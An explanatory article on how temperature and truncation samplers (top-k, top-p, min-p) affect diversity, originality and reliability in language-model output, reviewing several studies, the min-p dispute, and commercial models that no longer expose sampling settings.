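# Diversity and reliability in sampling from generative models

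## What a sampling setting changes, and what counts as novel or reliable

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large collection of examples and produces new items of the same kind, such as text, images or code. Language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind. A language model may give different answers to the same question because it draws each piece of an answer at random from a weighted list of candidates, a process called sampling.

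A few numerical settings control how far the draw may stray from the likeliest candidate. Loosening them makes the output more varied. Most people who use them believe it also makes the output less reliable, so that choosing a setting means trading novelty against reliability. The best-known setting, temperature, has a reputation as the "creativity parameter". Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested that label in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*

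The belief is hard to check as stated, because "varied", "inventive" and "reliable" each cover several quantities that can change independently.

### From scores to a random draw

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and temperature, written $T$, enters as a divisor:

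$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The program draws one token with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts again with the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Dividing one token's probability by another's gives $p_i/p_j = \exp((z_i - z_j)/T)$, so the ratio depends only on the gap between their two scores, scaled by the temperature. At $T=1$ the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it, but neither changes the ranking of the tokens. The formula is undefined at $T=0$, and in practice, as Peeperkorn and colleagues note, a setting of zero means always taking the top-scoring token, which is greedy decoding.

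Suppose the model has only three tokens to sample from, with scores 2, 1 and 0, and the third is an error. It samples ten times in a row, with the same scores each time.

| Temperature | Probabilities of the three tokens | Chance of ten steps without error | Effective number of valid outputs (out of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 85% | 39 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 39% | 338 |
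| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 13% | 756 |

The last column uses the definition of diversity from Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They compute the Shannon entropy $H$ of the model's distribution over the valid outputs only, then divide $e^H$ by the number of valid outputs that exist. The quantity $e^H$ is an effective count of outputs. It equals 100 when a hundred outputs are equally likely, and falls towards 1 as the probability concentrates on a single output. Here two acceptable tokens at each of ten steps make $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ valid outputs, and the effective count at the lowest temperature is about 39.

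With a 9% error rate per step, most ten-step outputs contain at least one error. Real models are more complicated than this example, because the scores change after every token and one bad token can disrupt the text that follows, but the same pattern appears in real text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) includes samples from a small model trained on news. At temperature 0, the model produced the same sentence about a company's share price every time. At 0.7 the sentences were distinct and fluent, at 1 they were grammatical but often incoherent, and at 2 they were ungrammatical.

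Caccia and colleagues also point out that temperature acts on each token's distribution and changes the distribution over whole texts only indirectly. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts directly would require comparing every possible text, which is intractable. Sharpening token by token instead makes sentences vary less at their beginnings than they would if one could sharpen that distribution directly.

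### Cutting off the tail

Keeping the temperature low works badly for open-ended writing, even if it prevents errors. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, a method that searches for a high-probability continuation, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling at temperature 1 drifted into gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

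Gibberish in sampled text has been blamed on the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together carry too much probability. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that the softmax never outputs an exact zero, so even absurd continuations keep a little probability. Fifty thousand tokens at one in a million each would add up to 5%, so about one in every twenty sampled tokens would come from the tail.

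Truncation removes the tail before the draw. The program keeps a set $K$ of likely tokens, gives all others probability zero, and rescales what remains:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in K} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in K$$

In top-k sampling, $K$ is the set of the $k$ most probable tokens. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used $k=10$ to write stories, on the reasoning that very unlikely words harm the output because the model never saw such mistakes in training. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, instead uses the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

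They argue for top-p because no fixed $k$ suits every position in a text. After "She opened the", hundreds of nouns would do, and a small $k$ excludes most of them. After "Once upon a", almost all the probability is on one word, and a large $k$ admits unsuitable words, whose probabilities then rise through rescaling. Top-p keeps more tokens when the probability is spread out and fewer when it is concentrated. The number it keeps also depends on temperature if the program applies temperature first. In the three-token example, $p=0.9$ keeps two tokens at $T=1$ and all three at $T=2$, whereas $k=2$ keeps two at any temperature. A newer rule, min-p, sets its cutoff as a fraction of the top token's probability.

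Discarding low-probability tokens has some theoretical support. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding every token below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model approximates. This guarantee is rather weak for reliability, because people do write false sentences and a token with nonzero true probability can still begin one.

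Users of some of the newest commercial models can no longer set temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three, and offers an "effort" level that governs how deeply the model thinks. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page for customers of Amazon's cloud service, the earlier Claude Fable 5 accepts either a temperature of 1.0 or no temperature setting, which suggests that the model still samples at a value the company has fixed. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores all three settings, according to the software developer Schmalbach. In these cases the provider now chooses the settings for the user, along with whatever tradeoff they involve.

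### New compared with what?

Raising the temperature makes a model's outputs for the same prompt differ more from one another. This increases diversity, which is novelty relative to the model's other samples and the only kind of novelty that temperature directly affects.

Originality is a different quantity from diversity, and measuring it means comparing an output with the model's training data. A model that recites a hundred different memorised poems has high diversity and no originality, and one that prints the same new poem a hundred times has the reverse. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures originality as the share of an output's n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) that never occur in the training data. It uses runs of four, five and six tokens, because nearly all shorter runs already occur somewhere in the data and nearly all longer ones do not.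 This method requires training data that researchers can search, and because it compares only wording, a close paraphrase of a known passage can score as original.

High originality is also easy to achieve, since even random letters have it. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore define novelty as the harmonic mean of originality $o$ and a quality score $q$, $2oq/(o+q)$, where both scores are between 0 and 1. Gibberish with $o=0.9$ and $q=0.1$ gets 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. They don't use human ratings alone because a novice may give high marks to a line of verse without knowing that the model copied it.

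People usually hope an inventive machine will produce something new to human knowledge, which neither diversity nor originality measures. A model might derive a theorem that appears nowhere in its training data but that specialists have known for decades. Peeperkorn and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on computational creativity, define novelty as dissimilarity to existing examples of a class. They add that an item's novelty means little unless the item is recognisable as a member of the class, a property they call typicality, since a text unlike all other stories may not be a story. Judging whether an output is new to human knowledge requires a person or a literature to compare it against, so experiments on sampling seldom attempt it and mostly report diversity or originality.

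### Reliable in what sense?

An output is valid if it is acceptable for the task, which may mean true, correct or well formed. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define a model's validity on a prompt as the total probability it gives to valid outputs. Because this is an average, two generators with the same validity can be very different to work with.

One difference is spread. Suppose one generator writes essays that all deserve 7 out of 10, while another alternates between 10 and 4. The averages match, but only with the first does a reader know what the next essay will be like. (When outputs are simply right or wrong, the average fixes the spread, so this matters for graded quality.)

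If each output is valid with probability $v$, independently of the others, a batch of $n$ outputs contains at least one failure with probability $1 - v^n$. At 99% validity, a batch of a hundred has a 63% chance of containing a failure. With greedy decoding, a batch can have the same average validity but a lower chance of containing a failure, because the model gives the same answer every time. If a greedy model answers 99% of prompts correctly, a batch of a hundred answers to one prompt contains a failure only 1% of the time, but in that case all hundred are wrong. Someone who can inspect a batch and pick the best item would prefer independent draws, while someone who must use every item unchecked would prefer the identical answers.

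The predictions discussed here are about *quality*. A generator could in principle produce unpredictable content of dependable quality, just as a die roll is unpredictable but always gives a number from one to six.

### Moving along a frontier and shifting it

If we plot reliability against diversity for every available setting, the upper edge of the points is the frontier, which shows the best reliability attainable at each level of diversity. A tradeoff is a move along this frontier, while an improvement shifts the frontier outward, so that higher reliability is attainable at the same diversity.

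The three rows of the table above lie on one such curve. Adding top-k with $k=2$ at $T=2$ rules out the error, so validity rises from 13% to 100%, while the effective number of valid outputs stays at 756. This improvement depends entirely on the error ranking last. If the error had ranked second, the same cutoff would have removed a good token and increased the error's probability, and the chance of ten steps without an error would have fallen from about 2.5% to 0.9%.

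Comparing two methods at one setting each cannot show that one has the better frontier. The first and last rows of the table could be mistaken for different models, since one is more reliable and the other more diverse, but they come from the same model at different temperatures. Even if one method scored higher on both measures, that would show it is better only near the settings tested, because the two curves may cross elsewhere.

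Caccia and colleagues showed that measuring quality without diversity had misled a line of research. Several groups had built text generators as GANs, in which one network learns to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones, and had reported better quality than ordinary language models. On a standard artificial test (lower scores are better), four GANs had scored between 6.91 and 8.74, against 9.40 for an ordinary model at temperature 1. Lowering the ordinary model's temperature to 0.4 brought its score to 5.50, and lowering it to 0.001 brought the score to 4.58, though the model itself had not improved. The test ignored diversity, so a model could score better by producing less varied text. When Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature and compared the full curves of quality against diversity, the ordinary models matched or beat the GANs throughout.

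### Creativity against control

The belief about temperature resembles a much broader claim about open-ended search, meaning algorithms that keep inventing without a fixed target, as biological evolution does. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a "fundamental tension between creativity and control" in such search, mainly because designers control its products only indirectly. An engineer who trains an image classifier specifies what it should do, whereas the designer of an open-ended system sets only the incentives and the environment, much like the regulator of an economy. Small changes to those conditions can lead to products that nobody foresaw.

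Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and tamed foxes within 30 generations, so it is possible to steer what evolution produces. But the people who brought cane toads to Australia caused serious ecological damage without solving the problem they meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues drew few firm conclusions and recommended studying controllability first in low-stakes but representative systems.

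In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) restate the claim more flatly for agents built on language models. They write that such agents trade control for creativity, and that people must keep updating the guidance they give these agents. Their position paper argues for the tradeoff but does not measure it.

Sampling makes it convenient to measure how much outcomes vary between runs. A model's distribution for a given prompt is fixed, so an experimenter can draw from it a thousand times, change one sampling setting, and draw a thousand more. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a similar test for open-ended search, which restarts a run from a shared point with different random seeds to see how far the copies diverge. Every draw from a sampler is already such a restart, whereas biological evolution provides only one run to study.

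The miniature leaves out accumulation. Within one output each token affects the next, so an early accident can spread, but the next output starts afresh from the same prompt. Sheth and colleagues use a definition of novelty under which this difference is decisive. Freeze an observer's predictions at time $t$, call them $M_t$, and let $L$ measure how badly they fit a later product $A$. The system keeps producing novelty if, for every later time $t'$, there is a still later $t^*$ with

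$$\mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t'})] < \mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t^*})]$$

This condition requires the products to keep getting harder to predict. Repeated draws from a fixed distribution can never meet it, because at any temperature later draws are, on average, as predictable as earlier ones. Raising the temperature increases the level of surprise only once.

A sampler with a good trade-off between diversity and reliability would not show that an evolving agent is controllable, but sampling results would still narrow down the source of the problem. If the two conflict even in a system without memory or changing goals, accumulation cannot be the whole explanation. If the conflict is avoidable there, the case made by Ecoffet and colleagues has to depend on features a sampler lacks, such as memory and changing goals.

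## Temperature tested on stories, poems and tool-use problems

If temperature controls creativity, readers should find stories sampled at a high temperature more novel than those sampled at a low one, and still be able to follow them. Peeperkorn and colleagues tested this on Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open chat model from Meta. Because the model was open, they could hold everything except the temperature constant. They used the most neutral prompt they could devise, "Write a story."

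They generated 100 stories at each of seven temperatures, evenly spaced from 0.001 to 2, and compared each story with the one that greedy decoding produces. They used edit distance to measure differences in wording, and compared embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text, to measure differences in meaning.

The wording already differed a lot from the greedy story at temperatures below 1, and going above 1 added little. Similarity in meaning fell slightly as the temperature rose, but the ranges at different temperatures overlapped heavily. Peeperkorn and colleagues concluded that a higher temperature raises the chance of finding an unusual story in a small sample, but doesn't allow stories that a lower temperature rules out.

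The second half of that conclusion follows from the softmax formula. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens or sets a probability to zero, so every story that can appear at temperature 2 can also appear at 0.334. But temperature does change how many samples it takes, on average, for a given story to appear, which matters to someone who reads only ten. For example, a token with a hundredth of the top token's probability at $T=1$ has a tenth of it at $T=2$ and a ten-thousandth at $T=0.5$.

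### What readers noticed

Peeperkorn and colleagues also recruited 36 people to rate a new set of stories, because a story's distance from the greedy story does not measure its quality. They wanted five new stories per temperature, but at a temperature of 0.001 the model could produce only one besides the greedy story, which left 31 stories in total. Each person rated five of them on five-point scales. Raters judged novelty and typicality by comparing each story with the greedy story, and judged cohesion (whether sentences, characters and events fitted together) and coherence (whether the story was easy to follow) without that comparison.

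| Rating | Change per unit of temperature | Standard error | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.31 | 0.14 | yes |
| Typicality | −0.10 | 0.12 | no |
| Cohesion | −0.18 | 0.11 | no |
| Difficulty of following the story | +0.24 | 0.12 | yes |

Going from greedy decoding to temperature 2 therefore raises novelty by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale and lowers coherence by about half a point. Both effects are small and in the direction people usually expect.

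Given their standard errors, the slopes relating temperature to novelty and to incoherence are about equal in size. Peeperkorn and colleagues call the correlation with novelty weak and the one with incoherence moderate, but they take those labels from the share of variance that their whole statistical model explains (39% for novelty and 65% for coherence). That share includes differences between the raters, so the slopes are a better guide to temperature's effect. The same kind of model explained 34% of the variance in typicality, even though temperature had no detectable effect on it.

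The ratings are noisy. Agreement between raters (Cronbach's alpha) averaged 0.64, below the 0.7 researchers usually want, and most of the raters had little experience of writing or reviewing stories. Some counted a switch of genre, such as to fantasy, as novelty. The experiment casts doubt on the label "creativity parameter", but it used only one prompt and one model, which is too little to measure the effect of temperature precisely.

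### Fifty candidates at a time

Peeperkorn and colleagues sampled with top-k at 50 because, without a limit, text deteriorates quickly at high temperatures. With this limit, their experiment could not show most of the damage that temperature can do.

Suppose that at some position fifty good tokens share 99% of the probability equally, and thirty thousand bad ones share the remaining 1% equally. Going from $T=1$ to $T=2$ replaces each probability by its square root and then rescales. Before rescaling, the good tokens have a combined weight of $50\sqrt{0.0198} \approx 7.0$, and the bad ones have $30{,}000\sqrt{0.01/30{,}000} \approx 17.3$. The bad tokens' share therefore rises from 1% to 71%. Top-k sampling with $k=50$ excludes them at both temperatures.

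So the experiment measured the effect of temperature among the fifty most likely tokens, many of which would be acceptable next words. It did not test how fast coherence would fall without that limit, or whether the excluded tokens would have added novelty that readers valued. A user who raises the temperature with no cutoff may see a much larger effect than these raters did.

### Originality and quality in one score

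Padmakumar and colleagues measured novelty against the training data instead of against a greedy story. They used five models from two families, OLMo and Pythia, whose developers have published the training text. Each model answered 250 prompts in each of three tasks. In the first, it continued a children's story from its opening. In the second, it followed an instruction to write one line of poetry, such as a line about "ray" that ends in "sea". In the third, it had to solve practical problems from the MacGyver dataset with a short list of household objects.

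Padmakumar and colleagues scored originality on runs of four, five and six tokens. For quality, another language model, GPT-4o, gave each output 1 to 5 points against a written rubric, and the researchers rescaled the points to run from 0 to 1. In a tool-use problem about fogged diving goggles, a solution that relied on hand soap got 1 point because the problem had stated that the soap bottle was empty.

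Two doctoral students rated 50 examples from each task using the same rubric. Their average ratings correlated with the model judge's at 0.53 to 0.62, while the two students' ratings correlated with each other at 0.70 or above. The judge is probably reliable enough for comparing averages over 250 outputs, but much less so for ranking two particular poems.

The combined score $h = 2oq/(o+q)$, the harmonic mean of originality and quality, punishes imbalance. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.42, and 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.32, although the ordinary average is 0.5 in both cases. The penalty also determines which improvements are worth making. Starting from originality 0.8 and quality 0.2, another 0.1 of originality raises the score from 0.32 to 0.33, whereas another 0.1 of quality raises it to 0.44. In general,

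$$\frac{\partial h/\partial q}{\partial h/\partial o} = \left(\frac{o}{q}\right)^2$$

so when originality is four times quality, a small gain in quality counts sixteen times as much as an equal gain in originality.

If a setting steadily moves outputs from all quality and no originality to all originality and no quality, the combined score must rise and then fall, because it is zero at both ends. A peak is therefore expected, and the interesting results are its location and height.

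### Where the score peaks

Padmakumar and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.5 to 2 on OLMo-7B, a base model (one trained only to predict the next token). Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so each prompt included five worked examples. The table gives quality, originality (measured on five-token runs) and the combined score, in that order.

| Temperature | Stories | Poetry | Tool use |
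|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74, 0.30, **0.40** | 0.24, 0.36, **0.13** | 0.41, 0.50, **0.39** |
| 0.75 | 0.79, 0.32, **0.44** | 0.37, 0.35, **0.18** | 0.45, 0.51, **0.44** |
| 1 | 0.77, 0.37, **0.48** | 0.39, 0.41, **0.26** | 0.46, 0.52, **0.43** |
| 1.5 | 0.56, 0.48, **0.46** | 0.36, 0.49, **0.33** | 0.37, 0.60, **0.42** |
| 2 | 0.28, 0.55, **0.30** | 0.31, 0.55, **0.33** | 0.29, 0.70, **0.37** |

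The paper calls this pattern U-shaped, but it is an inverted U. The score peaks at a temperature of about 1 for stories, between 0.75 and 1 for tool use, and around 1.5 for poetry. If originality is measured on four-token runs instead, the poetry score is still rising at 2. Padmakumar and colleagues advise tuning the temperature for each task.

In all three tasks, quality was worse at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. These top rows are more surprising than the hump, because the lowest temperature is usually thought to be the most reliable. In poetry, quality was 0.24 at 0.5 and 0.39 at 1, a gap too large to be chance with 250 outputs, though the gap in stories is small enough to be noise. Originality was also higher at 1 than at 0.5 in every task, so raising the temperature that far improved both measures, and for this model the tradeoff between them begins only at about 1. A likely reason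 is that small base models repeat themselves at low temperatures, as GPT-2 did with its Mexican university.

Padmakumar and colleagues compute the harmonic mean of quality and originality for each output and then average the results. For stories, this score falls between temperature 1 and 1.5. The harmonic mean of the table's average quality and average originality instead rises from 0.50 to 0.52, which would put the peak at 1.5. The published score is stricter because each output must be both good and original to score well. If one output has originality 0.9 and quality 0.1, and another has the reverse, both averages are 0.5, but each output scores 0.18. Scoring each output separately is the right choice for a reader who wants one good new story, since neither output is one.

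At temperature 2, story quality fell to 0.28, far worse than anything Peeperkorn's raters reported. The stories they rated came from a model that was ten times larger, was tuned for conversation, and sampled from only the fifty most likely tokens. Any of these differences could explain the milder result.

### Better models and cleverer prompts

Changing the temperature moves the model along a frontier, with originality on the axis where the previous section had diversity. Post-training, the further training that uses example answers and human or machine preferences to turn a base model into an assistant, appears to shift this frontier. Padmakumar and colleagues sampled OLMo-7B-Instruct, the post-trained version of the same model, only at temperature 1, but that result is still informative because it can be compared with the whole curve from the sweep.

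In all three domains, the post-trained model's scores for quality and originality lie beyond the curve the base model traces as temperature varies. In poetry, the post-trained model scored 0.62 for quality and 0.71 for originality, while the base model never exceeded 0.39 for quality or 0.55 for originality at any temperature. In stories, the post-trained model scored 0.85 for quality and 0.42 for originality. The base model's best quality there was 0.79, with an originality of only 0.32. In tool use, the post-trained model scored 0.62 for quality. The base model never exceeded 0.46, and it matched the post-trained model's originality only at temperatures where its quality was even lower.

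These results come from one pair of models, and the size of the gain in poetry may partly reflect the task, since instructions for writing a line of verse closely resemble the post-training data. Padmakumar and colleagues also note that an earlier study by Lu and colleagues found less originality after post-training. They suggest that the results differ because Lu and colleagues compared outputs with a large collection of web text instead of the models' own training data. Originality is also distinct from diversity, and much other evidence shows that post-training reduces diversity.

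Increasing model size helped less consistently. OLMo-7B scored higher than OLMo-1B on quality in stories (0.77 versus 0.61) and tool use (0.46 versus 0.28), with almost the same originality. Its poems were more original but no higher in quality, and the combined score for poetry barely changed (0.258 versus 0.255). The larger Pythia model did better than the smaller one in poetry and tool use but worse in stories.

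Padmakumar and colleagues also report that the models' text was less novel than human writing. Only two of the three tasks compare models with people, because the reference stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In tool use, the reference solutions scored 0.73 on the combined measure against 0.56 for the post-trained model. In poetry, the post-trained model scored higher, 0.59 to 0.36, but the human lines came from poetry websites and Reddit. Some of them may well be in the training data, in which case the measure would count them as unoriginal even if their writers copied nothing.

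Prompting did less than post-training. Denial prompting asked the post-trained model for an answer, listed the ideas in it, and banned those ideas from the next attempt, for three rounds. In stories, this raised originality on six-token runs from 0.68 to 0.73 but cut quality from 0.85 to 0.74. In tool use, it cut quality from 0.62 to 0.56 without raising originality. Asking for novel, high-quality work had similar effects. Both methods mostly moved results along the frontier between originality and quality, but in tool use the results fell inside it.

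A third method worked slightly better. Padmakumar and colleagues scored 1,000 spare examples from each dataset on quality and originality together, then put examples from the top tenth in the base model's prompt. A ban on earlier ideas, by contrast, encourages only originality. Both measures rose a little in poetry and tool use, but there was almost no change in stories.

### Accuracy on other tasks

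Story and poem prompts can have many good answers. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, tested six abilities, most of which allow fewer good answers. They ran twelve open models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, with top-p at 0.9, and asked each question three times. The table shows the relative variation in score across temperatures for the most affected model in each size class.

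| Ability | 1–4 billion parameters | 6–13 billion | 40–80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 192% | 163% | 77% |
| Creative writing | 187% | 155% | 82% |
| Following instructions | 155% | 117% | 22% |
| Summarising | 154% | 89% | 4% |
| Causal reasoning | 146% | 49% | 19% |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 122% | 56% | 20% |

Most of this variation comes from a sudden drop at high temperatures. Scores for following instructions stayed nearly flat across the ordinary range, up to a temperature of 1. Small models' scores had dropped sharply by 1.3, the next temperature tested, and medium models' scores did the same one step later, at 1.6. Large models lost less, and mostly at 1.9, the highest temperature. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study by Renze, which found that temperatures between 0 and 1 had no significant effect on problem solving.

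They leave the mathematical explanation to later work, but the softmax formula suggests one. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1.5 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 1.5. If larger models have wider score gaps between good and bad tokens, they need a higher temperature before the bad ones become likely. A temperature of 1.3 would then produce different amounts of randomness in different models, so a recommended temperature would not carry over between models.

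Accuracy did not always fall as the temperature rose. On counterfactual questions with three possible answers, the medium and large models did slightly better at a temperature of 1.3 than at lower ones. Translation results fit the usual belief more closely and were best at temperatures close to zero.

For creative writing, Li and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1.3 for medium and large models. This is their weakest result, based on 84 samples judged by GPT-3.5. When they repeated the temperature sweep on three models with different top-p cutoffs, the curves for translation and causal reasoning kept almost the same shape (correlations of 0.98 or more). But for creative writing, the curve at a cutoff of 0.9 correlated at −0.33 with the curve at 1.0 (no cutoff). Either the scores are mostly noise, or the effect of temperature on creative writing depends on which tokens the cutoff allows.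 The second possibility would also limit what anyone can conclude from Peeperkorn's stories.

Li and colleagues then built a selector that predicts which ability a prompt needs and sets the temperature to match. Compared with a fixed temperature of 1, it raised average accuracy on a set of language-understanding tests from 25% to 49% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 60.0% to 61.2% for one with 8 billion. It did not raise accuracy for the largest model. Much of the smallest model's gain came from a yes-or-no test of word meanings, where its accuracy rose from 20% to 50%. Random guessing would also score 50%, so the lower temperature probably stopped the model from giving unusable replies and did not improve its understanding of the words.

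### Who can still set the temperature

All these experiments used open models, which anyone can run with any sampler. Outsiders cannot repeat them on many of the strongest commercial models, because the providers no longer let users set the temperature.

In its developer guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI instructs developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request that uses reasoning, the working-out that a model does before it answers. Developers cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the settings are never available on those models. They can turn it off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the instruction does not apply when they do.

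OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, says Anthropic withdrew the settings with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns developers that some values now cause an error on Claude Fable 5.2. According to AWS's listing, *Claude Fable 5.1*, the preceding version allows a temperature of 1.0 or a top-p of 0.99, but not both in the same request. If those are also the defaults, the model samples from almost its full distribution, and its developers must keep errors rare without relying on a low temperature.

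Gemini 3.7 Flash, the successor to Gemini 3.6 Flash, also ignores the old settings, according to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*. As Schmalbach points out, a successful request doesn't prove that an application still behaves as it did. A developer who chose a temperature of 0.2 for consistency would see no error and might not notice that the setting no longer had any effect.

For the 3.7 model, Google recommends controlling determinism through the thinking level and a response schema. A schema fixes the form of an answer, such as its fields and whether each holds a number or a word, but the content can still vary. The thinking level is a less obvious substitute for temperature, which has a known effect on the distribution of the next token. More reasoning could make answers converge on the correct one, or it could lead the model to reason differently each time.

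## The dispute over min-p sampling

The damage a high temperature does depends largely on the cutoff used with it. Min-p is a cutoff designed to keep text coherent at high temperatures. Andrew Baker conceived it and shared it with hobbyists who use open models. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) then published tests of min-p and concluded that it improves both quality and diversity. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, chose the paper for an oral presentation in 2025. Three researchers at Stanford reanalysed the evidence and concluded that min-p improves neither.

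### A cutoff relative to the top token

Min-p takes the probability of the likeliest token, $p_{\max}$, and multiplies it by a fraction $b$ that the user sets, usually between 0.05 and 0.1. It keeps token $i$ only if

$$p_i \ge b \, p_{\max}$$

and then rescales the remaining probabilities, as other cutoffs do.

Suppose one token has probability 0.5 and 500 others have 0.001 each. Top-p at 0.9 keeps 401 tokens, since 0.5 + 400 × 0.001 = 0.9. Min-p at 0.1 sets its threshold at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and keeps only the most likely token. If all 500 small tokens are errors, top-p leaves a 44% chance of an error at this step (0.4 out of 0.9), and min-p leaves none.

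Now suppose that 100 of the 500 tokens are valid alternatives. Top-p chooses arbitrarily among tied tokens, so it keeps about 80 valid ones and 320 errors, and the chance of an error is 36%. Min-p still makes no errors, but it excludes all 100 alternatives and gives the same token every time. Because the 500 tokens are tied, no cutoff based on ranking could separate the valid ones from the errors (see the next section).

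At any single position, top-k or top-p could keep the same tokens as min-p with the right setting, since all three keep some number of top-ranked tokens. Top-p at 0.5, for example, would also have kept just one token at the first position. The rules differ in how the number of tokens kept changes from one position to the next. Suppose the next position has twenty acceptable tokens, each with probability 0.05. Min-p at 0.1 keeps all twenty, whereas top-p at 0.5 keeps ten. Top-p would need a setting of 0.5 or less to exclude the errors at the first position and more than 0.95 to keep every good token at the second, so no single value suits both. The theoretical case for min-p depends on how often real text contains pairs of positions like these.

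Min-p also loosens as the temperature rises. If the program applies the temperature first, the rule keeps a token when its score is close enough to the top score:

$$z_{\max} - z_i \le T \ln(1/b)$$

This is the same as keeping every token whose original probability, at $T=1$, was at least $b^T$ times the top token's. With $b=0.1$, that fraction is a tenth at $T=1$, a hundredth at $T=2$ and a thousandth at $T=3$.

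Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at $T=1$ but only 34.4% at $T=3$. At the higher temperature, min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", while top-p also keeps "water" and "moisture".

### The evidence for min-p

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, which a model solves by writing out its reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B.

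| Temperature | Top-p at 0.9 | Min-p at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| 0.7 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| 1 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 1.5 | 48.4 | 67.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Up to a temperature of 1 the two samplers perform equally well. Above that, accuracy falls with both, but more slowly with min-p.

Min-p also did better than top-p at high temperatures on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At $T=2$, Mistral 7B scored 26% with min-p and 6% with top-p. But each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the model stayed below 30% at every temperature. Min-p probably kept the model producing usable answers, but the result is little evidence that those answers drew on any knowledge.

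For creative writing, GPT-4 Turbo judged each sampler's texts against texts sampled from the same generating model at $T=1$ without a cutoff. Min-p at 0.1 and $T=1.5$ won 56.5% of the comparisons (±3.7 points), while top-p's best setting won 51.3%. In the appendix, the same min-p setting won only 52.9% with a different random seed, so part of its lead was luck.

In the human study, 54 participants read three short samples of stories by Llama 3 70B for each setting and scored the samples from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. These are the averages for the looser cutoffs, which the study called its higher-diversity settings.

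| Temperature | Rating | Plain sampling | Top-p at 0.9 | Min-p at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |
| 1 | Diversity | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |
| 2 | Quality | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 |
| 2 | Diversity | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| 3 | Quality | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 |
| 3 | Diversity | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 |

Min-p has the highest average in every row, but always by less than half a point. All participants read the same three samples for each setting, so a sampler's scores could depend partly on luck. The other half of the study used stricter cutoffs, but plain sampling has no cutoff to tighten, so participants rated two sets of stories from the same plain sampler at each temperature. At $T=1$ the two sets scored 7.55 and 7.96 for quality, and 7.08 and 7.66 for diversity. Different stories, or a different place in the survey, can thus change an average by about as much as min-p's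 leads.

### The reanalysis

The version of the paper that ICLR's reviewers read had no column for plain sampling. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) found the missing scores, a third of all the ratings, in the published data. Nguyen and colleagues added them after the critics pointed out the omission.

The original paper said that min-p "consistently scored higher" than top-p in all settings, and supported this with one statistical test on all the ratings pooled. A pooled test can show only that min-p scored higher on average. The pool also included top-p at 0.1, a cutoff so strict that readers gave its stories about 2 out of 10 for diversity.

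Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran twelve tests on the data in the table above, comparing min-p with each of its two rivals on each rating at each temperature. Min-p did significantly better in five of them at the 5% level. Since some of many tests are likely to pass by chance, they then applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Only min-p's lead over plain sampling in quality at $T=3$ passed the stricter threshold of about 0.4%.

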